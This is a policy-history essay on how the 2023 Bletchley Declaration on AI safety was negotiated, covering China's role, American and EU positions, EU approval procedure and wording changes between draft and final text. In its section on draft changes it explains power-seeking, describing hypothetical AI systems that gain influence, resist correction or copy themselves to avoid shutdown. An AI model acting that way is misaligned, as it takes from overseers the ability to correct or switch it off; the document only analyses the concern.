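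Drexel read two of these points as aimed at the United States. He told Henshall that Wu was alluding to the American chip restrictions when he spoke of every nation's right to develop AI. Wu's defence of openly released models came when some people in the West were growing wary of them, and Chinese developers benefited from them. Both readings are plausible, though Wu named no country in the passages that news agencies quoted.

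The delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched on 18 October at its Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in its overseas infrastructure programme. Kate Yuan, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the delegation also planned bilateral talks in Britain. Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit* lists the principles China put forward: common and cooperative security, equal emphasis on development and security, and consensus through dialogue.

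Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* adds a call for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. China counted itself among them, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) described it as "a developing country" that wanted to pool wisdom for a governance framework with broad consensus. The description is odd, since Britain had invited China because it was a leading AI power, but it let China speak for a much larger group than the few countries that build frontier models.

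Most of these themes have some counterpart in the declaration.

| What Chinese officials called for | Closest wording in the declaration | Who else had reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
| AI under human control | "Human-centric" AI, human oversight, issues of control | Britain, which had named loss of control as a focus of the summit in September |
| Equal emphasis on development and security | An opening on AI's benefits; pro-innovation and proportionate regulation | Britain, which called its own approach "pro-innovation", and Germany, which wanted opportunities on the agenda |
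| Mutual respect between countries | National circumstances and applicable legal frameworks | Britain, the EU and the United States, which regulated AI differently |
| Global participation and more say for developing countries | An internationally inclusive research network; cooperation with further countries | The developing countries at the summit |
| An equal right of every country to develop and use AI | No direct equivalent | |
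| Sharing AI on open-source terms | No equivalent | |

Such a match does not prove that China asked for the clause. Every phrase in the upper part of the table had at least one other likely sponsor, and Britain could have written any of them in advance to make agreement easier. Britain also could not have copied wording in the draft dated 16 October from China's published initiative, because China published it two days later. Chinese officials could, however, have raised the same ideas weeks earlier in Beijing.

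In a speech on the day the declaration came out, Wu asserted an equal right to develop AI, but the declaration contains no such right. It supports helping developing countries build capacity, which is a less demanding promise, and it does not mention trade in chips. China agreed to the text without these points. It may have proposed stronger wording and lost, or it may have kept them for the speech because it knew that the United States would not accept them.

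China also accepted the fourth paragraph, which refers to catastrophic harm, with little sign of reluctance. The researchers in Beijing had used much the same categories of risk, and on 26 October several Chinese academics, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel told Henshall he would not be surprised if the academics had cleared the paper with officials first, since the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. He was guessing, but such approval would help to explain why the reference to catastrophic harm caused no known trouble with Beijing.

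### Two rooms on the second day

On 2 November Wu joined the ministers' session that Donelan chaired, while Sunak met the like-minded countries and the companies. At the ministers' session China backed the "State of the Science" report. Like the other countries, it could nominate an expert to the report's panel, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to chair.

Outsiders had trouble telling whether China took part on the final day. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China that day. Sunak did not answer directly, but said that some people had opposed inviting China, others had predicted that it would never agree to anything, and "both were wrong". The next day China's science ministry announced that Wu had been present on the Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*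 (2023). When reporters asked why he had missed the public events, the ministry told them to contact the British. It declined to say why China had not joined the testing agreement.

The agency's headline conflated two meetings. Wu attended the ministerial session, not the one that Sunak chaired with Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. Reuters suggested several reasons for his absence from the photographs, including that Dowden had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries, and that Wu, a vice-minister, was junior to the other participants. The British government did photograph him with Donelan at a bilateral meeting that same day.

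The restricted session produced the statement on testing. The UK Government listed as participants the European Union and ten countries, which were the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. It also listed ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Clifford told the committee that nine companies had signed up. The official list is longer only because it counts Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately.

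The participants supported testing new models both before and after release, for risks to society as well as to national security. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test the models developed in their own countries. They planned to share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. They also hoped to bring in more countries and to help developing countries gain the ability to run tests.

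Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the declaration were therefore not participants. Some accounts get this wrong, including one by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who took part in the closed session and was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, describes a joint commitment to testing by 28 governments and the leading companies, and credits Britain with getting China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign it. None of the four is on the list. He seems to have confused the declaration with the testing statement, which was easy to do a week later, when both were being called agreements on AI safety.

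Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked Clifford what disagreement had kept China from signing. "There was no disagreement on that," Clifford told the committee. He said Britain never asked China because it had judged early on that discussing such intrusive testing with China would not be appropriate.

Clifford called this "a jurisdictional issue", since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. That explains why Britain had little practical need of China's signature, but not why Brazil, India and Kenya were also outside, since people there could use American models and had as much interest in knowing whether they were safe. Clifford also said that the like-minded countries had aligned values and long-standing cooperation on security, which covers more of the cases.

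Bell also worried about what it would mean for everyone else if Chinese developers escaped testing. Clifford, who said he was not an expert, answered that China's controls on its companies were already much stricter than anything in the West, partly for political reasons, since a state without freedom of speech has to restrict what models can say. But censorship rules do not necessarily show whether a chatbot can help someone plan a biological attack, and Clifford did not claim that they did. He hoped the two sides' standards would converge over time, but thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime.

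The split let Sunak tell his party that China had taken no part in the security session, while China could report at home that its minister had attended on both days. It is not public whether Beijing knew in advance what the security session would produce.

### Was late 2023 a narrow window?

Clifford doubted that Britain could have obtained the same text in May 2024, because he thought China had felt behind in AI at the time of the summit. He told ChinaTalk that American chip controls had seemed to be working then, but that within a few months Huawei's chips were less far behind than people had expected. He acknowledged that he might be "too pessimistic".

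The first half of the claim has decent support, at least as a description of the technology. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Ernie Bot, its main Chinese rival, even when users wrote in Chinese. Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* likewise put Chinese language models behind American ones, but ranked China ahead in facial recognition.

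It is less certain whether weakness made Beijing willing to talk. Drexel speculated that it might have done so in two ways. Leaders who thought export controls had put American capabilities out of reach could favour strict international safety measures to slow the United States down, or join safety talks to buy time for their own developers. Neither motive requires a sincere fear of AI. More simply, some Chinese officials may have been worried for the same reasons as British officials, in which case their interest would not disappear when Chinese models improved.

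Later events fit that possibility fairly well. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, the month Clifford had used as his test. The White House stressed systems that are "safe, secure, and trustworthy", while a Chinese embassy spokesman told IT Brew (2024) that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable" and to serve sustainable development everywhere. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists other contacts in the fourteen months after Bletchley. The two countries jointly signed United Nations resolutions on AI and agreed to limit its integration into nuclear weapons control systems. Unofficial dialogues between experts also multiplied.

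China's rhetoric about risk grew stronger over the same period. Singer (2024) reports in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that by October 2024 Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, and the Communist Party had called for a body to oversee AI safety in a plan for the economy and society. Singer was arguing for British engagement with Beijing, so he had reason to stress the encouraging signs. But these were official statements and decisions, and they came after the window had supposedly begun to close.

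Clifford's strong claim, that a more confident China would see no reason to engage at all, does not hold up. A weaker version, that China would still hold bilateral talks but no longer join broad international statements, might. The May 2024 talks were the only formal round between the United States and China for a long time, and no later contact produced another text in which the two countries and more than two dozen other governments jointly described frontier AI and its dangers. A briefing from Brookings (2026), an American think tank, found a widening divide between the United States and China across the AI summits of mid-2026, which would fit the weaker version. However, the American position had also shifted, and Clifford's explanation covers only China's.

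Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, calls the declaration the first international agreement signed by both China and the United States since a 2018 deal on fishing in the Arctic Ocean. That claim is too strong if non-binding statements count as agreements. Clifford told the committee that the communiqué of the G20, to which both countries belong, already had a line on AI. The declaration was new in that both countries agreed on frontier AI in particular.

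The contacts of 2026 are the hardest to reconcile with the claim, because by then China seemed less anxious about depending on American technology. After a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump said that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own, according to an account from Fudan University. This was Trump's description of Chinese motives, and he had just said that the subject did not come up. But if he was right, China was turning down chips it would once have welcomed, and it still went on to agree to talks on AI risk.

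On 25 September 2026, after another meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has said the talks with China aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a concern close to the misuse that worried the governments at Bletchley. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, has spoken more broadly of a race to the top on safety. As of early October, the two governments had set a November deadline for their next exchange but had published no joint text.

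## What the United States and the European Union wanted from the text

The United States and the European Union were both writing their own AI rules when the communiqué circulated. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The European Union was in the last stages of negotiating its AI Act. Both therefore had reason to make sure the communiqué did not conflict with their domestic plans.

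The public evidence about the American position consists mainly of speeches from the week of the summit, when the text was already finished. More evidence is available about the EU's position. Bloomberg saw documents describing two requests by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council of the EU, where member governments meet, kept dated records of how those governments approved the text.

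### Harris and the "full spectrum" of risk

Vice-President Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the afternoon of 1 November, during the first day of the summit at Bletchley. She began by accepting the British concern (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She said that AI could help people launch cyberattacks on a new scale or make biological weapons, and that these threats demanded global action because they could endanger humanity's existence.

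She then asked whether harms that were already happening were also existential for the people who suffered them. Her examples were a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also asked whether it was existential for democracy when people cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that governments that wanted to define AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

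Harris's argument depends on a change in the meaning of "existential". In debates about AI the word usually refers to the survival of humanity, but Harris applied it to a single life. A critic could reply that the two problems need different remedies, because a court can free a wrongly imprisoned man but nobody can reverse a catastrophe on the scale that worried the British. Harris did not answer that objection, but her conclusion still holds, because she claimed only that governments should include the smaller harms when they talk about safety, not that the harms were equally large.

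Harris's definition was broader than Britain's. Britain's September paper had confined the summit to misuse and loss of control, and left bias and misinformation mostly to other bodies. The declaration calls present harms critically important but applies the phrase "particular safety risks" only to frontier AI, so it does not adopt Harris's definition. She also spoke too late to have changed the wording. American officials may have made the same argument privately weeks earlier, but her speech is not evidence that they did.

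Harris treated Bletchley as one of several places where the United States could promote its views. She mentioned the summit once and did not mention the declaration. She intended American domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy", and named the G7, the United Nations and a range of other governments as partners. She also announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible military use of AI, and that ten philanthropies had initially committed $200 million to AI in the public interest.

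The United States and Britain competed to some extent over who would lead on AI. *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), which announced Harris's trip on 26 October, says the trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. It also gives the date of her London speech, so the White House had planned the speech for the summit's opening day at least six days ahead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the new measures presents them as proof of American leadership, a role Sunak wanted for Britain. But neither Harris nor Raimondo criticised the British text. On 2 November, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), Harris praised Sunak's "great leadership in bringing us all together", as a guest would be expected to do.

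### Raimondo's narrower case

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came much closer to the declaration. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she described the meeting's purpose as addressing the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She traced these dangers to misuse and to the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". The declaration's fourth paragraph names the same two sources.

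Harris addressed civil society, business leaders and diplomats in London, and said that she would speak "more broadly" than the summit's subject. Raimondo spoke to the governments that had agreed the text. Together, the two Americans supported Britain's focus on frontier AI without accepting that AI safety was limited to it.

Raimondo also said the United States was working to expand information sharing, joint research and "ultimately policy alignment across the globe" on advanced AI. She recalled that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age, and said AI would need every country to commit to preventing misuse. The declaration contains no promise to align policies, and its wording reflects an expectation that they will differ. The word "ultimately" suggests that she did not expect alignment soon, so the difference between her speech and the text does not show that the United States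 sought a stronger clause and failed to get it.

### Why Washington had little to lose

The declaration placed weaker demands on American companies than Biden's order did. In the seventh paragraph, the governments only "encourage" developers and others to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Harris said that under the order AI developers "will be required" to give the government the results of their safety tests. Raimondo first said, more softly, that the order directed her department to "ask" frontier developers about their safety and cybersecurity measures and their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but she then called these "reporting requirements". On either description, the United States could endorse the seventh paragraph without doing anything new.

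The declaration's legal form also suited the United States. An American president can endorse a political statement on his own authority, whereas a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Harris acknowledged that Congress had not yet acted on AI and called for legislation, arguing that without it some companies would put profit ahead of public safety. The administration could not be sure that Congress would pass such a law, so it was in no position to promise one to other countries, and the declaration did not require it to. The clauses on national circumstances also left room for the executive order and for the separate American safety institute that Harris and Raimondo announced.

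This explains why nothing prevented the United States from agreeing to the declaration. The simplest explanation for why it also wanted one is that the administration believed what Raimondo said about the risks. China's agreement may have made the text somewhat more valuable, although American officials seem to have expected little from Beijing.

Biden's successor, President Trump, had the same freedom. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit, while 60 other participants signed it, according to Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*. Neither refusal broke the Bletchley Declaration, because its signatories had promised only to continue their dialogue and to look forward to the next meeting.

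It is unclear who negotiated the wording for the United States. Clifford's frequent contact with the White House and the Commerce Department suggests that officials in both places saw drafts. Neither Harris nor Raimondo named a negotiator.

### The Commission's two reported requests

The best evidence of what any participant other than Britain wanted is in Bloomberg's report on the draft of 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch learned from the draft and documents circulated with it that the European Commission was pushing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and wanted any agreement to "fall in line" with the Union's own AI law. These are the reporters' summaries, so the Commission's exact words and the strength of its demands are not public.

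The request for a process hardly challenged Britain, which had made such a process one of its five objectives on 4 September. The Commission may have been supporting the British plan, or it may have thought the draft too vague about what would follow the summit. In the final text, the participants refer to future AI Safety Summits, support a research network and look forward to a meeting in 2024. This fits the request, but Britain was already planning follow-up meetings and would probably have included something similar without it.

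The request about legislation mattered more because the AI Act was unfinished. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It would ban a few uses and put strict duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, including assessing and documenting each system before putting it on the market. It would require disclosure for other systems, such as chatbots, and leave the rest, such as spam filters, largely alone.

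Britain had defined frontier AI for Bletchley by what a model can do, whatever its use, and the same general-purpose model can write a poem or screen job applicants. A declaration that treated capability as the only sensible test of risk would have fit poorly with the original design of the EU's AI Act, which judged risk by use. The EU's own negotiators were then discussing how to cover the most advanced models as well. They met on 24 October, eight days after the date on the draft, and reached a political agreement only in December. Others in those talks could have cited wording the Commission accepted at Bletchley against it, though there is no sign that anyone did.

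"Fall in line" could mean that the Commission wanted only to avoid a contradiction between the declaration and the Act, or that it hoped other countries would adopt European methods. The published text avoids a contradiction. Its fifth paragraph allows countries to classify risks according to their own legal frameworks, which permits the Act's approach without recommending it to others. Such a recommendation would have been difficult to agree because Harris wanted American policy to serve as the global model. The text was acceptable to both sides because it did not favour either approach.

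Milligan and Deutsch connect the second request with two dangers, the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and advanced systems that "lose control". Britain's September paper had already covered both, so their appearance in the declaration is poor evidence of European influence. However, the Commission's interest in them suggests that it did not object to Britain's choice of subject.

### What von der Leyen and Jourová argued in public

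Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, spoke in the restricted sessions on 2 November, the day after the declaration came out. Her *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023) proposed a system with four pillars. Independent scientists would have public money and access to supercomputers to evaluate AI. Countries would agree on procedures and standards for testing. Developers would have to report and follow up every significant incident, as airlines do. Trusted organisations would feed an international system of alerts.

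The declaration partly covers the first two. It supports a scientific network and mentions evaluation metrics and testing tools, but it leaves the metrics and tools to each country and sets no common standard. It does not cover reporting incidents or issuing alerts. Von der Leyen was describing what should come next, in a first session on priorities "for 2024 and beyond", so these gaps do not show that the EU lost an argument over the text.

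She differed most sharply from the declaration on law. Public authorities "must put in place binding principled rules", she said, and must have the power to intervene when companies' own controls fail. She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it. She said the AI Act would regulate "only on the high risks", and that a new European AI Office would enforce the common rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states.

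The American and European positions were closer than the usual picture of a voluntary America and a regulating Europe suggests. Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments a minimum and wanted legislation to follow, but in November 2023 only von der Leyen had a bill close to adoption. Neither speaker mentioned the declaration her side had just endorsed, and von der Leyen did not suggest that it fell short. Sunak met her that morning and welcomed the EU's support for the declaration, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023).

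Seven weeks after the summit, Věra Jourová, the Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency, wrote about it in the Brazilian newspaper Valor. *Ficção científica ajuda a regular IA* (2023), "Science fiction helps to regulate AI", opens in a pub near Bletchley Park shortly before the meeting, where a man sat down opposite her with a paperback by Isaac Asimov, who had imagined laws for robots decades earlier. According to the summary at the head of the article, people must keep control of robots and AI so that truth and human rights can prevail. The summary combines loss of control, which was Britain's concern, with the harms that Harris had stressed. But the article appeared after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and was at least partly an argument for European rules, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission had said in October.

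### How 27 governments approved the text

The Commission could not endorse the communiqué for the Union on its own. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-660/13, that the Commission had needed the Council's approval before signing a non-binding text with Switzerland. The institutions agreed on a procedure for such texts the following year. *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), an entry in the Austrian Parliament's register, links the approval of the Bletchley communiqué to that procedure. The parliament receives copies of many Council papers and lists them publicly, even when the papers are restricted.

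Britain's target date for the final wording was 25 October, and there is good evidence that it met this target, or at least thought it had. The Austrian Parliament's entry *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) lists a Council document of that date, number 14673/23, whose title ends "Final version of the communiqué". The document is restricted, so outsiders cannot check whether it matches the published text word for word.

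The title also supports what Kluckert, the German junior minister, said about the EU's part in the talks, because it refers to the Commission's "intention to coordinate" the member states' positions and to endorse the communiqué for the EU. Germany and the five other member states with their own places at Bletchley could presumably also speak to Britain directly, while the remaining 21 could take part only through the EU.

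Approval took five days from the date of that paper. On Friday 27 October the member states' representatives in Brussels took the communiqué as an item without discussion, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023). At the same meeting they heard a report on the 24 October talks on the AI Act, which was still unfinished. They sent the communiqué to a written vote. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) gave each government until five o'clock on Monday afternoon to vote yes or no.

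By then a government could no longer use the vote to amend the text, but it could attach its own statement. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) reports that all delegations voted in favour and does not mention any statements. Before publication, 49 national governments had approved the text in some form, counting the 21 EU members that are not on the published list. Those 21 had approved the Union's endorsement but had not endorsed the text in their own names.

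The vote covered "the approval of the negotiations" as well as the result, so EU governments were formally approving negotiations that had already produced a final version. The same thing happened before the Seoul summit in 2024. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) explains that the Commission combined the procedure's usual two steps because the organisers had told it late that there would be documents to sign. Britain's tight timetable may have had the same effect in 2023.

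The Seoul paper also shows most clearly how member states could influence such a text. The Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials, invited written comments and revised the drafts in response. The Council allowed later changes as long as they did not affect the substance of the EU's position. If the Commission worked similarly before Bletchley, some of the wording may have come from governments that had no seat at the summit.

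The need for a vote probably also discouraged late changes, because from 27 October any government that wanted to alter the substance would have been changing a text on which 27 others were already voting. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the Council used a written procedure again for the Paris statement.

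### Why the last sentence matters to the Union

The declaration's last sentence counts international organisations as "governments" and "countries" only when they act "in accordance with their legislative or executive competences". A competence is a power to act, and the EU has only the competences that its member states have given it by treaty.

The text needed a definition of "countries" that covered the EU, because it refers to countries throughout and the EU is not one. Without the definition, listing the EU under "The countries represented were" would have been odd, and it would have been unclear whether a phrase such as "policies across our countries" applied to it. The definition includes the EU in each of the declaration's promises.

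The reference to competences limits the Union's participation. The Union can pass laws on AI products sold in its single market, and the Commission can enforce some of them, which corresponds to the "legislative or executive" competences in the text. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. When the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, the Union therefore commits to act only within its own powers. A member state worried about the Commission gaining power over security would have found the text easier to accept with that limit.

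No other participant needed the clause. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the summit, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes, but the United Nations is not on the list of participants. The Commission or a member state probably asked for the clause. The British drafters may also have added it unprompted, since Britain had belonged to the EU until 2020 and its officials knew the problem well. The UK Government attached the same definition to the testing statement of 2 November, where it mattered at least as much because the statement dealt with national security.

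### Policy echoes in the wording

Some phrases in the declaration resemble American or European policy language, but there is no record that either side requested them. Most are too common to trace to one source. Harris and Raimondo both used the administration's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The declaration includes "safe" and "trustworthy" but not "secure", and adds "human-centric" and "responsible". The Commission had used "human-centric" for years, but Chinese officials also liked the idea, and the word was already in the draft of 16 October.

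The reference to regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" is also hard to attribute to one party. Raimondo said that the United States managed risks "so that we can maximize its potential", von der Leyen said that the AI Act would "harvest the benefits", and Britain had long described its approach as pro-innovation. Von der Leyen's principle that responsibility should grow with a model's capability resembles the declaration's "particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers, but that phrase, again, was already in the draft more than two weeks before she spoke.

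The phrase "common principles and codes of conduct" in the fifth paragraph almost certainly alludes to the G7. Kreab's *EU Insight, 3 November 2023* (2023), a consultancy's newsletter, reports that the G7 and the EU had just agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. They announced these on 30 October, five days after the date of the "final version" in the Council's files. If the phrase was in that version, the drafters knew about the G7 agreement before it was announced, which is likely because all seven G7 members and the EU took part in both negotiations. Any of the eight could have suggested the phrase.

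A much closer match is in the declaration's eighth paragraph, which places the work on shared risks "in the context of a wider global approach to understanding the impact of AI". At Bletchley, von der Leyen recalled that "last summer" she had called for countries to join forces for "a global approach to understanding the impact of AI". She was probably referring to her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, a month before the draft that Bloomberg saw. She said at Bletchley that when she made the call, she had in mind something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

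An identical run of eight words is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Commission may have proposed the phrase, or Britain may have borrowed it to please the EU. Bloomberg did not quote that part of the draft, so we can't tell when the phrase was added. It is still the best textual evidence that anyone outside the British government influenced the declaration.

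## How the wording on extreme risk changed between draft and final text

Two Bloomberg reporters saw a draft of 16 October 2023, and their report is the only public evidence of an earlier text. They quoted fewer than 200 words of the draft, while the final declaration runs to about 1,100. Most of the quotations concern extreme risk, and three of the quoted sentences have close counterparts in the declaration's fourth paragraph, so readers can follow the changes there almost word by word. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed many of the same passages but took them from Bloomberg.

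The table compares the excerpts in Milligan and Deutsch's report with the final text that the UK Government published. The last column gives a judgement on whether each edit changed the meaning or mainly the tone.

| 16 October draft | Declaration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Tone |
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" | Meaning, slightly |
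| "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" | Meaning |
| Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Meaning |
| "not fully understood" | "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | Meaning, if the addition is new |
| The "frontier" of "general-purpose AI" | The "frontier" of "AI", with a definition | Meaning |
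| Narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | Narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" | Tone |
| "potentially dangerous" (twice) | "potentially harmful" (twice) | Tone |
| The safety of "these capabilities" | The safety of "these AI systems" | Meaning, slightly |
| AI "must be designed" | AI "should be designed" | Mainly tone |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Meaning, slightly |

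Two of the comparisons are less certain than the rest because Milligan and Deutsch attribute the sentences with "potentially dangerous" to "the draft and other documents" that Britain had circulated, without specifying which document each came from. Both sentences reappear in the declaration's seventh paragraph with few changes, so they probably come from the draft.

### "Catastrophic" and "dangerous"

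A Bloomberg headline said Sunak wanted countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and they did so in the declaration, which uses the word "catastrophic" once. Two adjectives in that sentence changed between the draft and the final text, but the governments kept the statement that such harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional".

The change from "significant" to "serious" may have been a side effect of changing "most dangerous capabilities" to "most significant capabilities". The sentence would then have contained "significant" twice, and an editor would naturally have replaced one of them. If anything, "serious" is slightly stronger than "significant".

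Changing "dangerous" capabilities to "significant" ones had more effect, because it removed the warning that some capabilities deserved particular worry. A significant capability may simply be an important one, such as skill at designing proteins, which can help people develop medicines. The new wording is still reasonable, since the same skill could help someone make a weapon and the danger depends partly on the user.

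The word "dangerous" occurs four times in the published excerpts of the draft and nowhere in the declaration. It was replaced each time, in three cases with "harmful" or "capabilities that cause harm", which mean nearly the same thing. This suggests that somebody objected to the word itself. Governments that wanted to attract AI companies may have disliked calling the companies' products dangerous, though no participant has said so.

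The declaration does not define "catastrophic". A week later, Clifford gave the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee two rather different examples. The first was AI that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon in a way that was previously out of reach. The second was the "more catastrophic risks" that could follow when societies put more of their social and economic processes under the control of AI systems, which could happen gradually and without an attacker. A government could agree to the sentence with either example in mind, or while thinking both very unlikely, because the governments affirmed only that there was "potential" for such harm.

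The final declaration does not mention human extinction. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, places that statement just before Sunak announced the summit. The published excerpts of the draft do not mention extinction either, so there is no sign that negotiators removed a reference to it.

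The word "catastrophic" has been useful to people who want stricter rules. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that standards for advanced AI should draw on those in high-risk industries, where developers have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. The paper cites the chief executives' statement on extinction, then cites the declaration as governments' acknowledgement that catastrophic harm is possible. The citation is accurate, but would not have been if the declaration had referred only to "serious harm".

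### Misuse and control

In the draft, misuse and issues of control were the sources of "the most significant" risks at the frontier, whereas in the declaration "substantial risks may arise" from them. Dropping the superlative matters more than adding "may". The draft ranked these two dangers above any others at the frontier, but a government can accept the final sentence and still believe that another danger is just as important. The added "may" makes little difference because both versions already refer to "potential" misuse.

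Clifford's evidence may help explain this change. He named the breadth of the term "safety" among the unresolved questions but did not mention any dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Governments that wanted bias or economic inequality to count as safety issues had a reason to resist a ranking that put misuse and control first. The declaration still gives frontier AI its own paragraph and calls understanding its risks "especially urgent".

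The phrase about control changed more. The draft described cases "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Researchers call this power-seeking. They reason that more money, computing power or access to other systems would help a system pursue almost any goal, and that it cannot pursue the goal at all if people switch it off. A capable system might therefore gather influence and resist correction even if nobody designed it to do so. Experts disagreed in 2023 about whether real systems would behave this way.

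The declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording no longer describes a system seeking anything, and "unintended" refers to the intentions of the people who built or used it. The new phrase is also much broader. Clifford told the committee that part of safety was how closely a system's response matches what the user intended. By that standard, alignment problems range from small ones, such as a chatbot misunderstanding a request, to very large ones, such as a system copying itself to avoid being shut down.

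The broader phrase still covers power-seeking, because a system that gained influence people did not want it to have would not be behaving as they intended. If an operator wanted a system to gain influence over everyone else, the system would be doing what its operator intended, but the governments' other category, intentional misuse, would cover that case.

The draft explicitly described governments' concern that AI might work to escape human control. The final text refers instead to AI that may fail to do what people intend, which is also true of most software. One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the text "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover", but still graded the wording "maybe B+" and slightly better than expected.

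Governments still discussed control of AI at the summit. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, told the committee that one of the questions at the roundtables was how far AI agents could act independently of the people controlling them. British researchers presented early findings in each session. The phrase "issues of control" also appears a second time in the declaration, in the seventh paragraph, among the problems that developers' plans should help to prevent.

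### Changes to what AI and its developers should do

The declaration replaced "must" with "should" in the draft's line that AI must be designed and used in a human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible way. Diplomats usually read "should" as a recommendation and "must" as a requirement, but neither word creates a duty in a text without legal force. One "must" remains, in the seventh paragraph, where the governments affirm that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle". The paragraph does not specify who has to consider it.

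Another edit to the same line gave safety more prominence. In the draft, "safe" was one of four adjectives in a list. The declaration puts "in a manner that is safe" first, then introduces the other three with "in such a way as to be". The construction is clumsy and looks like an insertion into a finished sentence. The fifth paragraph separates "safe" from the other three adjectives in the same way. Somebody seems to have wanted to distinguish safety from the general virtues that governments ask of AI.

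The passage on developers became broader. The draft excerpt published by Bloomberg places a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of frontier capabilities that are unusually powerful and potentially dangerous. The declaration assigns it to everyone who develops frontier AI, and "in particular" to those with unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. It also makes them responsible for the safety of "AI systems" rather than "capabilities". This is a somewhat larger responsibility, because a system can include the product around a model, such as its filters and its rules on who may use it. The governments name safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet this responsibility. Bloomberg did not quote anything similar from the draft, but the reporters may have left it out.

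The change from "clear" to "appropriate" evaluation metrics, by contrast, loosened the commitment. Outsiders can understand and check a clear metric, but an appropriate one only has to suit the government that uses it. Because the phrase appears in a passage about each country's own policies, two countries could test the same model by different measures and both keep to the declaration. The wording on testing tools, public sector expertise and research is identical in both versions.

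### What counts as frontier AI

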